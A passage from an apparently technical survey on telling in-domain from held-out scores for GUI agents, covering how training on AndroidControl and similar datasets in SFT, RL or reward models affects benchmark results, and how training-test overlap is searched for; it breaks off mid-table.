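| AndroidControl low-level | 93.3 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| AndroidWorld | 22.0 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 51.7 |

The 80.3% is an in-domain score, so readers should compare it with the scores of other agents trained on the same split. Training on that split did not guarantee a gain, since the low-level score ended slightly below the base model's.

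AndroidWorld gives better evidence of general skill, because the team describes no training on it at any stage. Success there rose by 29.7 points, nearly three times the gain on AndroidControl's high-level test. The starting figure may be a little low, since *Android Coach* measured the same base model at 25.9%, but using that figure would reduce the gain by only about four points. Nearly two thirds of the gain came after training on the shortest tasks, which suggests that the agent was partly learning to produce well-formed actions rather than to complete long tasks.

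Nong and colleagues also compared training methods on their private data. They trained the same model on the same samples with SFT, ordinary RL, and RL with tasks ordered by difficulty. Average success was 60.8%, 71.9% and 75.7% respectively on their online test, which covers the same six app categories as the training data. The same data can therefore lead to a success rate 11 points higher when used in ordinary RL than in SFT. If that holds for AndroidControl, an agent that used it only in SFT probably benefited less than one that used it in RL, and describing both as "trained on AndroidControl" hides this difference.

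### One dataset for both stages

Developers can use the same dataset in both stages and still keep the individual samples apart. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for desktop software in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, using 700,000 samples for supervised fine-tuning and a separate 10,000 for reinforcement learning. Their dataset, GroundCUA, has 3.56 million annotated elements on about 56,000 screenshots from 87 applications. The task is grounding, with instructions such as "Open a new tab".

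They first ran the SFT model on its own training data and used 10,000 of its mistakes for RL, which gave a modest improvement. They then used 10,000 elements that SFT had not used and got what they call a more significant boost, though they give no figures for the comparison. This is consistent with the idea that RL needs new data, but many of the reused mistakes were also bad samples, with inconsistent labels or several acceptable answers, so a model could hardly learn from them even if it had not seen them before. Comparing RL on 10,000 random samples from the SFT data with RL on 10,000 random new ones would separate the two explanations.

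The SFT data contained 700,000 samples from 56,000 screenshots, an average of about 12.5 per screenshot. So although the elements in the RL data were new, most of them were probably on screens the model had already been trained on.

The evaluation shows how much shared applications can matter. All but four of the 87 applications came from UI-Vision, an existing benchmark, so Feizi and colleagues treat it as in-domain and report averages with and without it. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% on UI-Vision after SFT, while the best comparable SFT model scored 20.5%. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead over the runner-up was 5.4 points. Better annotation can't easily explain a lead about seven times larger on the one benchmark with the same applications.

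RL then raised the 3B model's score by 3.9 points on UI-Vision and by an average of 1.6 points on the other benchmarks. The 7B model gained 1.6 and about 1.3 points respectively, so the improvement was not always much larger on the familiar applications.

Feizi and colleagues also used the same RL data to train models that had gone through SFT on different datasets. The model trained on GroundCUA during SFT gained the least from RL on GroundCUA. The researchers attribute this to its higher starting score, which left fewer errors to correct. But RL was the other models' first exposure to GroundCUA, which may also explain their larger gains. Under either explanation, Δ depends on the data used in SFT, and a large gain across RL may partly reflect a gap in that data.

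GUI-Libra, by Yang and colleagues, likewise needs no live environment for training. Its training data comes entirely from existing open datasets, including a cleaned collection of 81,000 steps with long written reasoning. An offline test from any of those source datasets would be in-domain, whether the dataset was used in supervised training or reinforcement learning. Results on live benchmarks are better evidence of transfer. On AndroidWorld, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter agents beat their base models by 15.6 and 12.2 points.

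### Exposure through a reward model

*Android Coach* built its process reward model from successful recordings in AndroidControl and from earlier emulator runs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent to be trained, proposed eight actions for each recorded screen. A proposal counted as good if it matched the recorded action, with taps allowed to miss by up to 14% of the screen's width. GPT-4o wrote explanations for these labels. The reward model's training set had 20,000 examples, half good and half bad.

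During RL, the reward model's scores for individual steps had a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for completing the task. Adding these step scores raised the success rate from 37.0% to 39.4% on AndroidLab and from 39.1% to 41.1% on AndroidWorld.

These gains may understate AndroidControl's influence. The team used the same 20,000 examples to prepare the critic, another model that estimates how promising an action is and so influences every update. Without any preparation, the critic's training diverged. The run without step rewards may well have kept the prepared critic, and if so, it also depended on AndroidControl.

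The team tested only on AndroidLab and AndroidWorld, so nothing in the paper needs correcting. But if someone now tested the agent on AndroidControl, it would be misleading to say the agent was never trained on that dataset. Its demonstrations didn't come from AndroidControl, but its reward model learned from AndroidControl recordings. The paper doesn't specify which split those recordings came from. If they included test episodes, the reward model would have learned which actions the test accepts.

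*MobileRL* is a clearer case of test material in a reward model. AndroidLab has automatic checks for its 138 test tasks but none for the training tasks that the *MobileRL* team generated, so the team trained a model to judge success. They ran various agents several times on both the training tasks and the test tasks and trained the judge on the records of both, using AndroidLab's checks to label the records from the test tasks. The judge was right on 86% of a set of 1,000 checked records.

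The judge learned what success looks like on the exact test tasks, and then determined which attempts at similar tasks in the same apps to reward, though it never showed the agent how to do a test task. There is no sign that this inflated the results, as the 7B agent, which used the judge during RL, gained less on AndroidLab than the 9B agent, which didn't. This is weak evidence because the base models differ. The team left AndroidLab out of their comparison of RL components to avoid bias from the judge. *Android Coach* avoided the problem by using GPT-4o to judge AndroidLab attempts. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 92% of 100 records.

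### Is a public training split fair game?

Some researchers would see no problem with training on AndroidControl, because it provides 13,604 episodes for that purpose. A test from the same collection measures how well a method learns from those episodes and applies what it learned to new ones, which is sensible to measure. If every competitor trains on the same portion, differences in score reflect differences in method. More than half of AndroidControl's test steps also come from episodes with an unseen app, task or category, so the test does not merely repeat the training data. Treating disclosed training as a fault would also favour secrecy, because UI-TARS, whose data is unpublished, would look cleaner than an agent whose developers list everything they used.

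Others hold that any exposure to the family makes the test in-domain, however carefully the developers separate the episodes. The best evidence for this is in Li and colleagues' results, where going from 5 training episodes to 100 raised accuracy on high-level instructions by 16.4 points in domain and 16.7 points on unseen apps. A hundred episodes can't have taught the model much about apps that none of them contained, so it must mostly have learned things that apply across the dataset, such as the list of actions, the style of the instructions and the way annotators divide a task into steps. Some of that helps only on AndroidControl, not on Android phones in general. MobileRL's 46,900 samples are far more exposure than those 100 episodes, which contain about 550 steps.

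These positions conflict less than they seem to. Developers may use the training split in any stage they like, but they should describe the resulting score as in-domain. Comparing that score with the score of an agent that lacked the same training can be misleading. In the *CRAFT-GUI* table, GPT-4o scores 20.8% on the high-level test and the trained agent scores 80.3%, but GPT-4o also scores 0.0% for locating elements. The gap between the two agents probably has more to do with coordinates and formats than with knowing what to do next.

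Exposure differs in degree, though. Li and colleagues' fully trained model still scored 12.3 points lower on unseen apps than in domain, so "unseen app" remains a useful description within a dataset family the agent has been exposed to. An agent exposed to AndroidControl only through a reward model has benefited less from the dataset than one trained to imitate its annotators on 35,600 samples.

Withholding a family from RL therefore shows more clearly what RL changed, though it doesn't make the final score held-out. The table shows what each design permits, assuming that no test episode entered training and that the developers did not select checkpoints on the test. In every row, the base model's undisclosed data could add further exposure.

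| Where the test's family appears | Example | Claim the final score permits | Claim the change across RL permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | MobileRL agents on AndroidControl | In-domain accuracy | New data from the family did not cause the change, though SFT exposure may have made it possible |
| RL only | CRAFT-GUI on AndroidControl | In-domain accuracy | RL that included the family had this effect; familiarity and general skill remain mixed |
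| SFT and RL | GroundCUA-trained models on UI-Vision (shared applications) | In-domain accuracy | Further training on familiar material had this effect |
| SFT, with RL data unnamed | AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ | In-domain accuracy | The RL stage changed the score, for reasons that the published details cannot settle |
| Reward model only | Android Coach, if someone tested it on AndroidControl | Accuracy without imitation of the family, but not a held-out score | RL guided partly by the family had this effect |
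| No documented stage | CRAFT-GUI on AndroidWorld | Out-of-domain accuracy, relative to the documented training | Training on other data transferred to this family |

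## Telling new skill from familiarity with a benchmark

In Nong and colleagues' experiment, RL on AndroidControl's training split raised an agent's high-level score on that benchmark by 10.7 points. A gain like this can come from recalling test items, learning the benchmark's conventions (its action format and its annotators' habits), or getting better at using a phone. Only recalling test items is leakage in the strict sense. But learning the conventions also distorts comparisons, because an agent that knows them will outscore an equally capable agent that doesn't.

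| What the model learned | In the alarm task | Helps on a repeated item | Helps on new items from the benchmark | Helps on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of an item | This goal and this screen go with a tap at (510, 2090) | Yes | No | No |
| A convention | Annotators begin with an "open app" action instead of looking for the icon | Yes | Yes | Only where the convention is the same |
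| A skill | A plus sign usually means "add" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some knowledge falls between a convention and a skill. For example, waiting for a page to load makes sense on any phone, but one dataset may record the wait as an action and another may leave it out.

The AndroidControl steps used to test *UI-R1* suggest how much a benchmark's conventions can affect scores. Of these 7,868 steps, 608 (7.7%) are "open app" actions. Li and colleagues' matching rule also accepts a tap on the app's label, but under a stricter rule an agent that always taps the icon would fail all 608, however well it used the phone. The test also omits 576 of the full set's 8,444 steps and contains only the five action types that UI-R1 can produce. The missing steps are probably waits and long presses, which the researchers left out of the training data because they were rare. If so, an agent without those two actions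 couldn't score above 93.2% on the full test.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the same problem in language models. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the training text or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They object that models do it to different degrees, so a higher score may reflect only more preparation.

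They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

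where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation spent on training, *c*<sub>e</sub> is the point at which models start to beat chance, *r* is chance accuracy, ε is noise, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage nearly disappeared on both tests, mostly because the older models improved a lot. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning didn't remove all differences between models.

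Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether newer models had memorised answers or learned the conventions of the test format. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed for the model to pick from. The advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored its questions by continuation. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

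One remedy is to give every model the same, sufficient amount of task-specific training before comparing them. This can change a ranking considerably. On GSM8K, the 56 models compared moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) reports that under ordinary testing, 24 benchmarks agreed only moderately on how to rank 61 models, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. The rankings agreed better after identical fine-tuning.

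### The same preparation for GUI agents

Using AndroidControl's training portion to prepare every GUI agent for an AndroidControl test is difficult because agents express their actions differently. Many give a tap as a point, while the *MobileRL* agents predict a box, and the text-only agent in *Succeed or Learn Slowly* works from a list of on-screen elements. An evaluator would have to translate all 74,722 training steps into each agent's format.

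Translating an action is easy when only the notation differs. *SecAgent* (2026) used boxes in its data for locating elements and points in its navigation data, so it converted the boxes to points before SFT. Translation is harder when an agent lacks the action. An agent without "open app" has to find the icon, perhaps by going to the home screen and scrolling, but the recording goes straight to the opened app and contains none of those screens. The evaluator could make the comparison fairer by dropping every step that some agent can't express, but if one agent has no "wait" action, the test would no longer show whether the others wait at the right times.

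The remedy also relies on saturation, the point beyond which more task training adds very little. Otherwise, an agent already trained on AndroidControl keeps its head start when every agent gets the same additional training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found some evidence of saturation, since the older models in their experiment caught up. The evidence is weaker for AndroidControl, where Li and colleagues' in-domain accuracy on high-level instructions was still rising slowly when they reached the full training set.

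Even if the preparation did equalise familiarity, it could damage the agents under comparison. RL made the *MobileRL* agents better at completing tasks and slightly worse at matching AndroidControl's annotators. Fine-tuning them on the annotators' actions again might reverse both changes. The comparison would then measure how well each model can perform after fine-tuning, which is useful for choosing a base model, rather than how well the released agent works. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt make the same distinction when they recommend keeping direct tests for measuring deployment-ready performance. Developers of closed models may not allow such fine-tuning. It also takes far more compute than testing, about 10,000 GPU hours against 400 for the 56 language models.

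The choice of preparation data can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no data. The model is first trained by RL on a single question with a known answer. It is then trained on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. In principle this could work for taps, by rewarding a tap on the element that most attempts chose, but they leave agents that act over several steps to future work. Majority rewards can also teach a model to give the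 same answer to almost every question. On a medical benchmark, a model trained without the labelled example learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. A GUI agent might similarly learn to click on every screen, because clicks make up 64% of UI-R1's test steps.

Another approach is to rate the test items themselves. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, score each item on 18 scales, most of which describe the abilities and knowledge it requires. One scale, atypicality, runs from common to unique, which helps an analyst account for the chance that a model succeeded because it had seen something similar. They developed the scales for language models, so the scales would need to be adapted to screens and actions. This approach would avoid the problem of action formats, but a general rating of how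 unusual a step looks can't show whether a particular agent trained on AndroidControl.

Preparing GUI agents identically works best when they share an action list and the aim is to compare base models or training methods. It does not show how much of an existing agent's score came from a particular stage of training.

### A two-by-two experiment

Four training runs could answer that question. They start from the same base model and differ only in whether the SFT data and the RL data, independently, include a benchmark family. Other data replace the family wherever it is left out. The experimenter tests all four agents on that family and on an unrelated one that none trained on. With AndroidControl as the family, AMEX could supply the replacement data and GUI-Odyssey the unrelated test. Every run would have to use RL on stored steps, because AndroidControl's recordings can't run in an emulator.

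*A*<sub>sr</sub> is an agent's score on the family, and *B*<sub>sr</sub> is its score on the unrelated test. The subscript *s* is 1 if SFT included the family and 0 if not, and *r* is defined the same way for RL. The scores below are invented.

| Family in SFT? | Family in RL? | Score on the family (*A*) | Score on the unrelated test (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 | 50 |
| Yes | No | 70 | 53 |
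| No | Yes | 66 | 52 |
| Yes | Yes | 72 | 54 |

Including the family in SFT raises the score on the family by 10 points. It also raises the unrelated score by 3, which can't be due to familiarity with the family and so counts as general skill. Subtracting one gain from the other, a method known as difference-in-differences, leaves the part that is specific to the family:

$$D_{\text{SFT}} = (A_{10} - A_{00}) - (B_{10} - B_{00}) = 10 - 3 = 7$$

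The same calculation for RL gives

$$D_{\text{RL}} = (A_{01} - A_{00}) - (B_{01} - B_{00}) = 6 - 2 = 4$$

With the family in both stages, the specific gain is (72 − 60) − (54 − 50) = 8 points, less than the 11-point sum of the separate effects. If the family is already in SFT, adding it to RL raises the specific gain by only (72 − 70) − (54 − 53) = 1 point. In this invented case, a developer who used the family in SFT but kept it out of RL would have removed one of the eight points of familiarity.

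The four agents come from only two SFT checkpoints, one trained with the family and one without. Testing those checkpoints before RL takes little extra work and shows how much RL on other data adds to each. Published two-stage designs such as *MobileRL*'s lack this comparison.

*D* does not separate conventions from knowledge of the family's apps. If no test episode entered training, *D* shouldn't include recall, except of material the base model had already memorised and further training made easier to retrieve. To isolate the effect of conventions, the experimenter could change the test's format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ARC. For AndroidControl, this might mean rewriting the instructions in a different style and accepting any reasonable way of opening an app. Any part of *D* that disappeared would have come from conventions.

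No GUI study seems to have run all four combinations. Feizi and colleagues come closest. They ran RL on GroundCUA both for models whose SFT included it and for models whose SFT did not, but they have no matching runs with RL on other data. They warn against concluding that strong GUI models can't benefit from RL, and call for a more detailed study across architectures, reward functions and model sizes.

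### Where the calculation can fail

The design assumes that all four agents train on equal amounts of data, and deleting the family without replacing it breaks this assumption. Without AndroidControl, *MobileRL*'s SFT data would have shrunk considerably, and some of the resulting drop in performance would have come from having less data overall. Replacement data can be hard to find. AMEX, for example, has about 39,000 recorded steps, roughly half as many as AndroidControl's training portion, and covers fewer apps.

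Two runs with the same amount of RL data can also get different amounts of training signal from it. An agent trained on AndroidControl in SFT will get every attempt right on more of that dataset's steps, and those steps provide no signal in group-based RL. This could explain a small gain in the run that uses the AndroidControl family in both SFT and RL, even if the benefit of familiarity had no upper limit.

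The subtraction also assumes that general skill raises both scores by the same number of points, which may not hold if one test is harder. Suppose a general improvement removes one in ten errors on both tests. The family score rises from 60 to 64 and the unrelated score from 50 to 55, so *D* is −1 even though familiarity played no part. Repeating the calculation with the share of errors removed would show whether a result depends on measuring in points.

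Scores on both tests also need room to rise, and the agent that Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained had little room left on CAGUI. If a family score is that high before the extra exposure, *D* will be small however much the agent learned about the benchmark. On high-level tests the practical limit may be well below 100%, because an annotator's choice is sometimes only one of several reasonable actions. A score near the limit on the unrelated test causes the opposite error, because it hides gains in general skill and makes familiarity look larger.

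Random variation matters more for *D* than for a simple comparison because *D* combines four scores. If each score had an independent standard error of 1 point, *D* would have a standard error of 2. The invented 7-point effect would be clear, but the 4-point effect would be borderline. The difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate ones involves all eight scores and would have a standard error of about 2.8, so the 3-point shortfall could easily be noise. Repeating each training run several times would help more than adding test steps, because two runs on the same data can produce different agents.

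### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Some researchers argue that the training method matters as much as the data. If SFT makes a model memorise and RL teaches it to generalise, then training on a benchmark family with RL should inflate the model's score less than training on it with SFT. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* first trained a vision-language model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute.

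Chu and colleagues used two tasks. One is a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is navigation through city streets. The model was trained on compass directions, such as "northeast", and tested on relative ones, such as "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also changed the images, by switching between black and red suits in the card game and between New York and other cities in the navigation task.

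| Test condition | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation by text, new action list | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation by images, new action list | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, other colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation by images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

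SFT lowered the score in every row and RL raised it. By far the largest loss, from 80.8% to 1.3%, came when the list of actions changed. Guessing among the permitted turns should do better than 1.3%, so the model was probably ignoring the new instructions and still answering with the compass points it had learned. This suggests that a GUI agent trained on one action list may do badly when it has to use another, but it is little evidence of whether SFT makes an agent recall individual test items.

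The results also depend on Chu and colleagues' RL setup, in which a checking program reported whether the model's answer was right and the model could try again. On the card game, RL raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.48 points with one round. An offline GUI test allows one answer per step, so it is closer to the one-round setup.

RL did not erase the effects of SFT either. Without any SFT, the model's answers were too disorganised for RL to improve. When RL started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rule. An agent with heavy SFT on AndroidControl could have the same problem.

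### UI-R1's 136 tasks

*UI-R1* makes a similar claim for GUI agents. It compares a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL trained by RL on 136 tasks with the same model trained by SFT on 500 examples. It concludes that SFT loses much of its effectiveness outside its training domain, while RL generalises.

The 136 tasks consist of 101 clicks from the mobile part of ScreenSpot, which tests locating elements from instructions, and 35 other actions from AndroidControl. The 500 SFT examples are the entire mobile part of ScreenSpot. The researchers tested both models on all of ScreenSpot, including the mobile part, and on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. In the table, the ScreenSpot rows are plain averages of the published scores for icons and text.

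| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, mobile | 75.8 | 83.2 | 90.2 |
| ScreenSpot, web and desktop | 56.0 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 11.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 |

The mobile scores are not a fair test of either method. The SFT model had trained on every mobile item, and the paper doesn't mention removing the 101 RL items from the test. The base model had got all 101 wrong, because the researchers kept only hard examples. Its scores imply roughly 120 failures among the 500 mobile items, so the RL data may have included most of those failures. The researchers label only the web and desktop parts of ScreenSpot as out-of-domain, but the headline average of 83.3% includes the mobile part.

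On web and desktop screens, RL still leads by 8.8 points, and recall of mobile items can't explain that. But SFT also added 12.2 points there, more than the 7.4 it added on the mobile items it had trained on, perhaps because the mobile scores started higher. The claim that SFT fails outside its domain therefore rests on ScreenSpot-Pro, where accuracy fell by one point, or about 16 of 1,581 items.

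The two models differ in training data as well as training method. The RL data were selected for difficulty and included several kinds of action, while the SFT data were an unselected set of clicks. The paper's experiments show that choosing hard examples gives significantly better results than choosing at random. SFT on the same 136 tasks would have been a better comparison.

On AndroidControl's low-level test, which the researchers label in-domain, RL raised the share of steps with the right type of action from 79.3% to 94.3%. That is about 1,180 more steps, after training on 35 AndroidControl examples. Memorized answers can't explain the gain, because even if all 35 examples came from the test set, they would make up less than half a percent of it. So few examples also couldn't have taught the model much about the apps. It probably learned which of the five actions the test expects for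 a given instruction, although some of the gain may come from reading instructions better in general.

Other results complicate the division between SFT and RL. *PAL-UI* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with SFT alone, using only AndroidControl data. The agent reached 41.7% on GUI-Odyssey, a gain of 7.3% over the base model, and outscored the RL-trained GUI-R1-7B. PAL-UI can look back at earlier screens while planning, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training method, but SFT on one family evidently didn't prevent transfer to another. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL usually generalises better in vision-language models, but looks for the explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

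### RL gains that come from the base model

RL can also raise a score by drawing out answers that the base model has already learned. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated why RL improved the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little or nothing for Llama models.

Each model received the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and was asked to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%, close to Llama's. Qwen had almost certainly seen many MATH-500 problems in training, often with their solutions.

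Random rewards can help a model retrieve such answers because the RL method limits how far an update can move a token's probability, for example to within 20% of its old value, to keep training stable. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit applies. Random rewards then tend to push the token's probability up. At a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs that are already very likely, and on a memorised problem these often give the right answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes the effect as RL activating memorisation shortcuts.

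As a control, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, beyond the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. The control is imperfect because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics and the rewards gave partial credit for close answers. But it supports their argument that RL with correct rewards can teach a model something new, and that a gain on a contaminated test doesn't show that the model has learned something new.

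The Qwen base models also scored much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, a fixed conversation layout they had not been trained with. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach without the template.

Wang and Heckel go further and argue that many published gains in mathematical reasoning come from familiarity with the task. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27.1 points in published results. After every model received the brief RL preparation described above, the gap almost disappeared. The results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500 are similar:

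| Model | Published score | After the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| RL-trained version | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

A model is unlikely to learn enough mathematics from one labelled question to raise its score from 0.6% to 40.5%, so it probably had most of that ability already. The fall in the RL-trained version's score suggests that the published tests used somewhat different settings, which may explain some of the change in the gap.

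However, the preparation is also RL on mathematics. If RL teaches real skill, the base model gains some of it during the preparation, so equal scores afterwards don't prove that the original gains were only familiarity. For Qwen on MATH-500, the preparation may also have drawn out memorised answers. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by preparing models on half of the problems and testing them on the other half, and the results were nearly identical. This shows that the models learned little about individual problems during the preparation, but both halves could have been in Qwen's original training data. The method can still detect lasting differences, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, kept its lead.

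None of this shows that Qwen2.5-VL, the base model for UI-R1 and many other GUI agents, has memorised AndroidControl. To find out how much of an RL gain depends on what the base model already knew, a team that trains on AndroidControl steps could repeat the run with random rewards as a control. If the score rose nearly as much as with correct rewards, most of the gain can't have come from learning the recorded actions.

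## How overlap is searched for, and what the searches miss

An auditor who has both the training files and the test files can search them for overlap, but one who has only the finished model has to infer from its behaviour what was in its training data. Either way, the result depends on what counts as a match, which may be a whole record, an instruction, a screen or an app.

### Identifiers and whole records

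The simplest search looks for identifiers, such as episode numbers, that appear in both the training files and the test files. For AndroidControl this takes seconds, and it works even if somebody has resized the screenshots or reworded the instructions. It misses overlap when a repackaged version drops the numbers, and it produces false matches when two datasets both number their episodes from zero.

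Hashing finds identical records without using identifiers. The auditor puts each record into a standard form and runs it through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. Identical records get identical codes. But changing one pixel or one letter gives a completely different code, so two recordings of the same task won't match if the clock in the status bar differs by a minute.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) reports both kinds of search for StateAliasBench, a benchmark for world models, which predict the next screen after an action. The researchers trained a small model to work out what the current screen hides, such as the text on the clipboard, from earlier screens and actions. They compared its training data with the benchmark at five levels:

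| What the researchers compared | Distinct values in training | Distinct values in the test | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | 2,538 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Identifier of the whole recording | 1,658 | 800 | 0 |
| Identity of the task's target | 825 | 611 | 0 |
| Hash of everything the model sees | 2,516 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Complete action history | 1,741 | 854 | 0 |

The identifier rows are weak evidence, since records generated at different times usually have different names. The hashes are more informative because they can find copies even when the identifiers differ. The training set has 2,538 records but only 2,516 distinct hashes, so 22 records repeat the content of another under a new identifier. Hashing found no copies between training and test. Action histories also repeat within the test set, where 1,600 records have only 854 distinct histories, but none matches a history from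 training.

These checks look for complete copies and don't cover templates. The training and test data involve the same four kinds of hidden state: files, the clipboard, ordered lists and timers. The audit also leaves out 274 validation examples, because it counts only examples that updated the model's weights.

Finding no overlap at one level can rule it out at finer levels, but not at coarser ones. For example, two datasets with no apps in common can't share an episode, but datasets with no episodes in common may still share every app, template and annotator.

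The researchers knew that their training and test data shared screens, such as Settings pages and blank editors, and actions, such as taps. They argue that this is normal in GUI data and isn't leakage by itself. The argument is convincing for StateAliasBench because each of its 800 pairs has two histories that end on the same screen and continue with the same action but lead to different results. In one pair, the user copies different text in each history, then opens the same blank editor and pastes. Memorizing the editor screen doesn't help, because the result depends on what the user copied.

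A familiar screen can help much more in AndroidControl. Adding an alarm from the alarm list nearly always requires tapping the plus button, so a model trained on that screen has already learned where to tap.

### Thirteen words in a row

Auditors of terminal agents, which work by typing commands, have developed text searches further. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard search, which flags a training task if any 13-word sequence in its description also appears in a test task. The search found no matches between the paper's own dataset of 13,565 tasks and two versions of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, 2.0 and Lite.

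Of the six other datasets they checked, only TerminalTraj had matches. The search flagged 0.5% of its tasks as overlapping with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.2% as overlapping with the Lite version. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of 2.0, before training on TerminalTraj and 15.9% after. So training on a dataset with a few flagged tasks doesn't necessarily raise a score.

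A search that finds no overlap also doesn't rule out exposure by another route. Ivison and colleagues picked each model's checkpoint by its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, one of the tests they report, and searching the training text couldn't reveal that.

The 13-word window suits terminal tasks, whose descriptions are often long, but phone instructions are short. "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am" has twelve words, so it contains no 13-word window. Even if the training data contained an exact copy, the search would find no overlap.

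Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkBorne*, address this by checking whether any test instruction of fewer than 13 words appears in full anywhere in the training text. They searched the training instructions, the task metadata and 15,485 recorded attempts, including the output of the agents' tools, and found no overlap. This check would catch an exact copy of the alarm instruction but would miss a training version that said "Sunday".

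### A pair that differs in a name and a date

Suppose a training set contains this invented instruction: "In Simple Calendar Pro, create an event titled Lunch with Maria on March 14 at 1 pm". A test has the same instruction, but with Daniel and June 3 instead of Maria and March 14. The two tasks need the same actions, except for the text the agent types and the date it picks.

Each instruction has 17 words and so five 13-word windows. Every window includes the name, which is the eleventh word, so no window matches. The longest shared run, from "In" to "with", is ten words.

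Shorter windows do find the pair. Jaccard similarity divides the number of windows that two texts share by the number of different windows in both together. With windows of five words, each instruction has 13, and six of them are the same:

$$J_5 = \frac{6}{13 + 13 - 6} = 0.30$$

Embedding similarity dispenses with exact runs of words. A language model turns each instruction into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The auditor then computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

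$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The figure for this pair depends on the embedding model, but word counts illustrate the calculation. The two instructions share 14 of 17 words, so if each vector records which words an instruction contains, their cosine is 14/17, or 0.82. A learned embedding would also place "schedule lunch" close to "create an event", which word counts can't do.

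Now add a second test instruction that keeps Maria and March 14 but says "delete the event" instead of "create an event". This is a different task, yet it scores higher than the near-copy on every measure except the 13-word search:

| Comparison with the training instruction | New name and date | Delete instead of create |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-word windows | 0 | 0 |
| Longest shared run | 10 words | 11 words |
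| Jaccard similarity, 5-word windows | 0.30 | 0.37 |
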